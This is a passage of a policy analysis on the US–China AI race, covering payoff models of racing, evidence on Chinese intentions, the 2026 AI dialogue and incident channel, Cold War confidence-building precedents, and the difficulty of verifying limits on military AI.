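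RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking it. The proposal draws on measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

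The two camps disagree about whether a data centre is more like a missile silo or a missile defence. If it is like a silo, protecting it makes both sides calmer, because neither has to hurry in a crisis. But if it is like a missile defence, protecting it frightens the rival, because a state with a safe data centre could complete a bid for dominance without interference. A data centre that mostly serves hospitals and banks is closer to a silo, and one devoted to automated AI research is closer to a missile defence. Outsiders would often be unable to tell which kind they were looking at, and the same building could change from one to the other.

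### The case for a lead and the cases against racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and feared what an authoritarian state would do with it. He also thought a lead would make the technology safer. As Rendall and colleagues quote him, a country with "a healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it for time to make its AI safe. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

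The Armstrong model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a team far ahead can take more precautions than one barely ahead. But his argument needs a large lead and a leader willing to use it for precautions. Wildeford and Delaney estimated the American lead at six months, which was not large. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use a lead this way, because they see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration. They add that the plan requires China not to attack before the United States has secured its lead, and to accept American terms afterwards.

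Racing could also shorten the time available for safety research. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a race doubles the speed of development, so researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most from the most advanced systems, and that those systems can help with the research. But advanced systems do not make legislation or treaty negotiations much faster. Much of safety research also consists of testing whether systems are dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see little use in finding out that a system is dangerous if the race makes it impossible to stop.

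Katzke and Futerman warn that an effort to protect liberal democracy from China by racing to superintelligence could damage it in the United States. An AI that let the United States dominate other countries would also give enormous power to the few people who controlled it. The government would have to build it quickly and in secret, with little chance for the public to object.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a table of payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. They then lower the payoff for a joint race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because a decisive advantage is uncertain. They care more about the order of the payoffs than their size.

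| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

With the first set of numbers, racing is always better. With the second, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back (3 each), but racing is still better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a government with even a slight doubt about its rival would still race despite the two reductions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on two further points: a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and agreements with penalties can reduce what a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth only 2, a government should hold back as long as it saw at least an even chance that its rival would too.

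The answer also depends on whether a joint race is worse than defeat. If a joint race were worth −1 instead of 1, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility and leave it open. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, warns that both governments might race anyway, a situation it calls the "suicide region". Each would build the technology knowing it was unsafe, because only the winner would get the prize but everyone would share the risk of extinction.

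Scholars disagree about what kind of game this is. A 2025 RAND report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, like the Stag Hunt. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The label depends on the payoffs one expects. The race looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma to someone who thinks a country could win and survive, and like a trust dilemma to someone who expects the winner to face war or loss of control.

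### Is China pursuing superintelligence?

If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, the strongest reason for the United States to race disappears. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, examined public statements, investment and the concentration of resources, and found no support for the view that China was racing to build it. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In October 2026, they too wrote that China did not yet seem bent on racing.

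Beijing's policy gives this view some support. In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which set targets for the use of AI across the economy, including more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets fit the account in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which describes the AI competition as a marathon to spread the technology and criticises American security officials for seeing it as a sprint to AGI.

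Some Chinese companies also aim to build AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had already named AGI as his company's aim.

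A company's aim does not show that its government has chosen to race. Wu had customers and investors to impress, as American executives do, and Alibaba's spending also pays for ordinary cloud services. But this may not reassure American officials for long. If a Chinese company came close to superintelligence, Beijing could take control of the project, and they would have to plan for that. Chinese officials have the same problem with American companies, which have gone much further. They can also read statements such as President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from September 2026, which Rendall and colleagues quote.

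In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to several signs that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Some of these signs are weaker now. China has since blocked Meta's purchase of Manus and drafted export controls on its largest models, though the draft exempts technology that companies have already released openly. Ordinary industrial policy could also explain both steps.

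Public evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claims about the Chinese state better than his claims about Chinese companies. It cannot rule out a secret programme, although a large one would need chips that China finds hard to get and data centres that satellites could see. Stronger evidence that China is racing would be a state order to concentrate the country's best chips in one project, or a sudden end to publication and open releases by its leading laboratories. The United States can watch for both without starting a race of its own. If it instead assumes that China is racing and begins a national project, China will have a reason to do the same, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether China had already intended to.

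## What can the two sides agree on, and can it be checked?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should discuss AI and warn each other of accidents. They had not agreed to limit any weapon or any kind of software.

### What the texts say

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reads a Chinese statement of September 2026, that "AI must be kept under human control", as an echo of that sentence. The 2024 sentence covers the decision to launch, but not the software that warns leaders of an attack or lists their options. The United States had already gone further on its own, promising in its 2022 Nuclear Posture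 Review to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

The two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which each side could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Since the Geneva talks came earlier, "first" presumably means the first under the trade mechanism.

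Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement during Xi's state visit that week. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
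| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference matters little as long as everyone remembers that the American name covers all AI. An official who took it to mean only AI far beyond human ability might conclude that the channel did not cover a malfunctioning drone.

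Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Chinese text also reports that the two armed forces will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a Chinese autonomous boat rammed an American ship, the published texts do not specify whether officers should use the military line, the AI channel or both.

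### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe at least two different rules. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

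The broad version would require a person to approve each target that a drone attacks. Under the narrow version, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Both armed forces could probably accept the narrow version without changing what they do.

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (December 2026) quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which covers all AI but doesn't mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. An oral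 understanding can be sincere, but if the PLA or the Pentagon later fields a weapon that seems to break it, there will be no agreed wording to judge the weapon by.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have met separately or counted the Shenzhen talks as the exchange.

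### The declaration at A Coruña

The United States and China both declined to sign a broader declaration in February 2026, at the third summit on the responsible military use of AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries that sent delegations signed it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both governments had endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second summit's text in 2024.

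In an explanation summarised by Geopolitechs, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang said that Washington feared rules would slow its deployments and make it lose its lead, while Beijing found phrases such as "responsible use" vague and thought the text favoured countries already ahead. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so its account of American motives comes from a rival. The remark about China's need for room is more informative, because there Jin attributes to China the same motive as to the United States.

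Jin also thought that both governments doubted whether anyone could verify such rules, and that each worried the other would break them. At the summit, the Chinese delegate Li Chijiang promised that China would stay out of an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent.

### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Unlike arms control, in which states accept limits on their forces, these measures do not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. They can keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they cannot stop one that wants to attack.

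The United States and the Soviet Union tried many such measures. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for American intervention.

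In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to signal their manoeuvres. Their officers met every year to review complaints, even when relations were bad. Dangerous encounters became rarer, although Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988.

The first measures on land were weak. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states were to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise, Zapad-81, without giving the number of troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and allowed states to demand on-site inspections.

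These measures worked best when they covered specific conduct that both sides disliked and could see for themselves. They did not end the arms race, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Tensions eased after some of them, but it is hard to tell how much the measures contributed, because governments tend to sign such agreements when they already want calmer relations.

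The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. The two armed forces have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998, but China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings resumed in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), explains that Chinese officials do not want to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

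An AI incident that spreads in minutes would be over by then, but the channel could still help if Beijing authorised someone in advance to send a short holding message, such as "this was not ordered and we are investigating". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the maritime talks, finding that such dialogues can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see a practical use in attending. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposed a version of the 1972 naval agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft, which would fit these conditions well.

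### Signals that cost something

Beijing cannot learn from a warning channel whether Washington would exploit Chinese restraint. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined how a state can show that it would not exploit another's restraint. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it. An untrustworthy state can make the same promises as a trustworthy one, so a trustworthy state has to take some action that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take.

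A state cannot prove that it is trustworthy just by spending money, because an untrustworthy state would pay more to be believed. In the earlier game of building and restraint, mutual restraint was worth 4 and mutual building 2, so a trustworthy state gains 2 by persuading its rival to hold back. An untrustworthy state, which values building alone at 5, gains 3 because it will build while its rival holds back.

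An aggressive state has to lose more by sending the signal than a peaceful state does. Suppose a peaceful state loses 1 unit of value by giving up a weapon useful mainly for attack, while an aggressive state loses 4. If the rival responds by holding back, the peaceful state ends up 1 unit better off than if both sides had built weapons, and the aggressive state ends up 1 unit worse off. Only the peaceful state will therefore make the offer.

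Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The withdrawals included assault units and river-crossing equipment, which a country would have needed to invade West Germany but not to defend itself.

Such an offer is dangerous if the rival turns out to be aggressive, so governments usually start small. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* recommends that each government take unilateral steps that have fairly minor domestic drawbacks and suit its existing priorities. This can be consistent with Kydd's argument, because a step can be easy to defend to voters or party leaders and still deprive an aggressor of something it needs. The rival learns nothing from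 a step that an aggressor could take without giving up anything it needs.

### Four candidates, from the easiest to check to the hardest

Washington and Beijing could each take several steps that would bear on military AI without waiting for a treaty.

| Step | What a rival could check | What it could not check | How hard the step is to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible restraint in deployment | How many drones, launchers and landing craft stand where | The software on board, and hidden stocks | Hard, if reversing it takes months |
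| Disclosing tests and incidents | Tests in the open, and accidents that affected the rival | Tests and accidents at secret sites | Fairly easy, by leaving things out |
| Published weapons rules | The text, and some of the training | Whether units obey, and secret exceptions | Easy |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Laws and public orders | Almost everything inside the command system | Easy, but there is less reason to try |

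The first step is to limit where each side deploys military equipment, because satellites can check this repeatedly. For example, China could keep its landing barges away from ports facing Taiwan, and the United States could keep long-range drones off the island. If either side needed three months to move its equipment back, the other would have three months' warning. Small drones would be harder to monitor, since a government could store thousands of them in ordinary warehouses or ship them in containers.

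A government could also announce its larger tests of autonomous weapons in advance and report serious failures afterwards. The rival could compare these reports with what its radars and ships had detected. A report of an accident the rival had not noticed would be the most persuasive, because the government gained nothing by admitting it. But it would persuade the rival only if the rival could later confirm it, and the rival would never know how many other accidents had gone unreported.

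Published rules are useful mainly as a standard for judging a government's conduct. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The PLA has published nothing as detailed. American officials could learn from a similar Chinese directive which practices Beijing claimed to forbid, but an aggressive government could publish such a directive as readily as a peaceful government could.

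Limits on AI in nuclear command would be hard to check. No government will let a rival examine the system that would carry out its nuclear retaliation, because a rival that understood the system could disable it. But these limits may need less checking than the others, because neither government gains much by secretly letting a machine decide on nuclear war, and both would be among the victims if the machine made a mistake. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would be the most tempted to do it.

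A rival should respond most to the steps that are hardest to fake. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington is trustworthy. It expects a trustworthy Washington to hold back its deployments 80 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one to do so 20 per cent of the time. If Beijing sees Washington hold back, it should raise its estimate to 80 per cent, which is above the two-thirds that made holding back worthwhile in the earlier game. Suppose instead that Beijing sees Washington publish rules, which it expects from a trustworthy Washington 80 per cent of the time and from an untrustworthy one 60 per cent of the time. Its estimate should then rise only to 57 per cent.

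### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Suppose both countries promised that none of their drones would fire without a person's approval. An inspector might visit a base, read the code and confirm that it requires approval. After the inspector left, technicians could load a version that does not, and the drones would look the same.

Engineers can compute a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could record the fingerprint of the approved software and check it again on the next visit. But this would show only that the inspected drones were running the same software at both visits. The inspector would have to trust the hardware that reports the fingerprint, and would learn nothing about drones the owner had not declared.

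Inspectors also cannot tell how a drone will behave just from knowing which software it runs. Much of a modern AI system consists of numbers learned in training, and nobody can predict its behavior by reading them as they could a list of instructions. Testing would help, but the owner would object that a rival who had tested the targeting software would know how to fool it.

Even an honest promise of human control can mean very little in practice. If software proposes 100 targets and an officer has five minutes to approve them, each gets an average of three seconds. One government could call that human control and the other could call it automation because they define the terms differently.

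In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) conclude that verification is impossible. They note that the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory", and argue that computing time, model files, engineers and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage.) The example of the brief is sound, but the claim about inputs goes too far. Power stations are easy to see, and they themselves describe hardware as the most visible of the inputs they want to control.

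### What data centres, inspections and exercises could reveal

Training a very large model takes a lot of electricity, so an analyst can roughly estimate a site's computing capacity from the power it draws. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, allowing for cooling. At typical efficiency, those chips would take about six weeks to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Satellite images and power records could therefore show that a country was able to train such a model at a given site, but not whether it had done so.

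In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check developers' claims about their training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep the details of the run. Inspectors would then check whether the records on a sample of chips matched the run the developer had declared. The scheme needs chips that their owners cannot tamper with and a reliable list of who owns which chips.

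Such a list would have gaps. A count of declared chips would miss any that smugglers had brought in. Dodge and Hochberg mention that prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

Data-centre monitoring would be best at detecting a secret attempt to train a giant model, but it would reveal little about most military AI. This is because software that recognises ships can run on a chip inside a drone, and an order allowing drones to fire by themselves uses no computing.

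Inspections of bases could reveal somewhat more about weapons. Inspectors could count the drones, look for the radio links that let people control them, and see how many control stations a unit has. A unit with 1,000 drones and 20 operators is not steering each drone by hand. The inspectors would still have to ask what each operator approves, and they could not confirm the answer.

Observers at military exercises could watch people use the systems. They could time how long an officer spent on each target, or see whether a unit stopped its drones when ordered to. A government could stage this behavior for the observers, but it would have to train a unit to do so, and officers from both countries would at least learn what the other side considers correct procedure. In a joint tabletop exercise, officials could work through a fictional accident and discover where they misread each other, without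 revealing any code.

The incident channel is the easiest measure to test, because either side can use it and see who answers. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow sent test messages every hour. If Beijing repeatedly failed to answer regular tests, American officials would know not to count on the channel in a crisis, though answered tests would not show that Chinese leaders would pick up in one.

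### What unofficial dialogues have proposed

Scholars and former officials can discuss limits that their governments are not ready to propose. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

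AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, and the country under attack could not easily tell which. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wants energy, finance and healthcare protected too. He also asks for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

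A hotline and a definition would be the easiest of these to put in place. A ban on autonomous cyberattacks would be very hard to check, because the victim would see the intrusion but not who or what had ordered it. Such a ban could still give each armed force a reason to keep its own records of who authorised an operation, which officials could choose to show in a crisis.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, which would also go through different channels in each country. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department covers AI as well as nuclear weapons. Washington divides the work among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon.

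An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the Chinese side of the dialogue, recommends starting with the misuse of AI by non-state groups, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is sensible because both governments want to stop such groups and neither would have to expose its own weapons, though it would not address the military rivalry.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, in their original languages, to find common ground. They found that both countries worry about the reliability of AI systems and about how little outsiders can see of their workings. These shared concerns could support an exchange on testing methods, but the documents are largely about civilian AI, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA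 or the Pentagon would accept.

American experts disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo expects no arms control but hopes the governments will define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports both views and considers both too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* suggests that the two countries could also prepare to protect civilians if a crisis comes anyway. One advantage of this work is that each country can do much of it alone.

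### Would China use an agreement to catch up?

In an article published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argue that any AI arms control would favour Beijing. American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, they say, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They would rather use export controls to deny China technology and develop American AI as fast as possible.

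They support this with history. Germany broke the limits of the Treaty of Versailles, and the other signatories knew and did nothing. The Soviet Union broke many of its agreements too. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme spread nuclear knowledge that some countries later used in weapons programmes.

The Soviet record is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg allow. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which did provide for inspections, it destroyed 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. This contrast supports their view of limits that cannot be verified, including most limits on software, but is evidence against it where inspectors can count what is limited. The missile treaty also weakens their claim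 that treaties made it harder for Washington to learn about the weapons covered, because it let American inspectors into Soviet bases and factories.

Their objection has little force against the measures the two governments have adopted. A warning channel does not slow American laboratories or help China catch up. Beijing could misuse the channel to delay a response by calling a deliberate cyberattack an accident. But American officials would not have to believe the message, and they would find the excuse less convincing a second time.

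An equal freeze on advanced AI would be harder to agree on, because each side can expect it to benefit the other. If the United States complied while China kept working in secret, the United States would lose its lead, which is what Dodge and Hochberg fear. If both complied, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted, and Jin's account of A Coruña suggests that Beijing fears something close to this.

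### Can Beijing trust Washington?

Chinese doubts begin with the chip controls. A week before the Shenzhen summit, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed talks on AI but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Americans wanted to make AI safer or just weaken China's.

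American policy has also been unsteady. Biden agreed to the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons two months before he left office. In September 2026 Trump agreed to the alert channel while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Openness would also be riskier for China than for the United States if China is the weaker side, because it might reveal gaps that an opponent could exploit.

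Bessent answers that keeping a human in charge of major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". The Cold War gives that some support. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the years when Washington and Moscow set up their direct line and their naval agreement. Soviet leaders could want fewer collisions at sea even if they thought the embargo unfair. But China has a much larger economic stake in the restricted technology than the Soviet Union did, and its leaders may be less willing to separate military safety from export controls. They broke off the maritime talks because of Taiwan, even though those talks made both navies safer.

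The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute in Washington, responds to both sets of doubts by arguing that talks require "mutual self-interest" rather than mutual trust. This is persuasive for accidents, because neither government wants the other to mistake a runaway program for an attack. It is much less persuasive for drones around Taiwan or the search for Chinese missile submarines, where one side might gain from cheating and each government would need to see what the other had given up.
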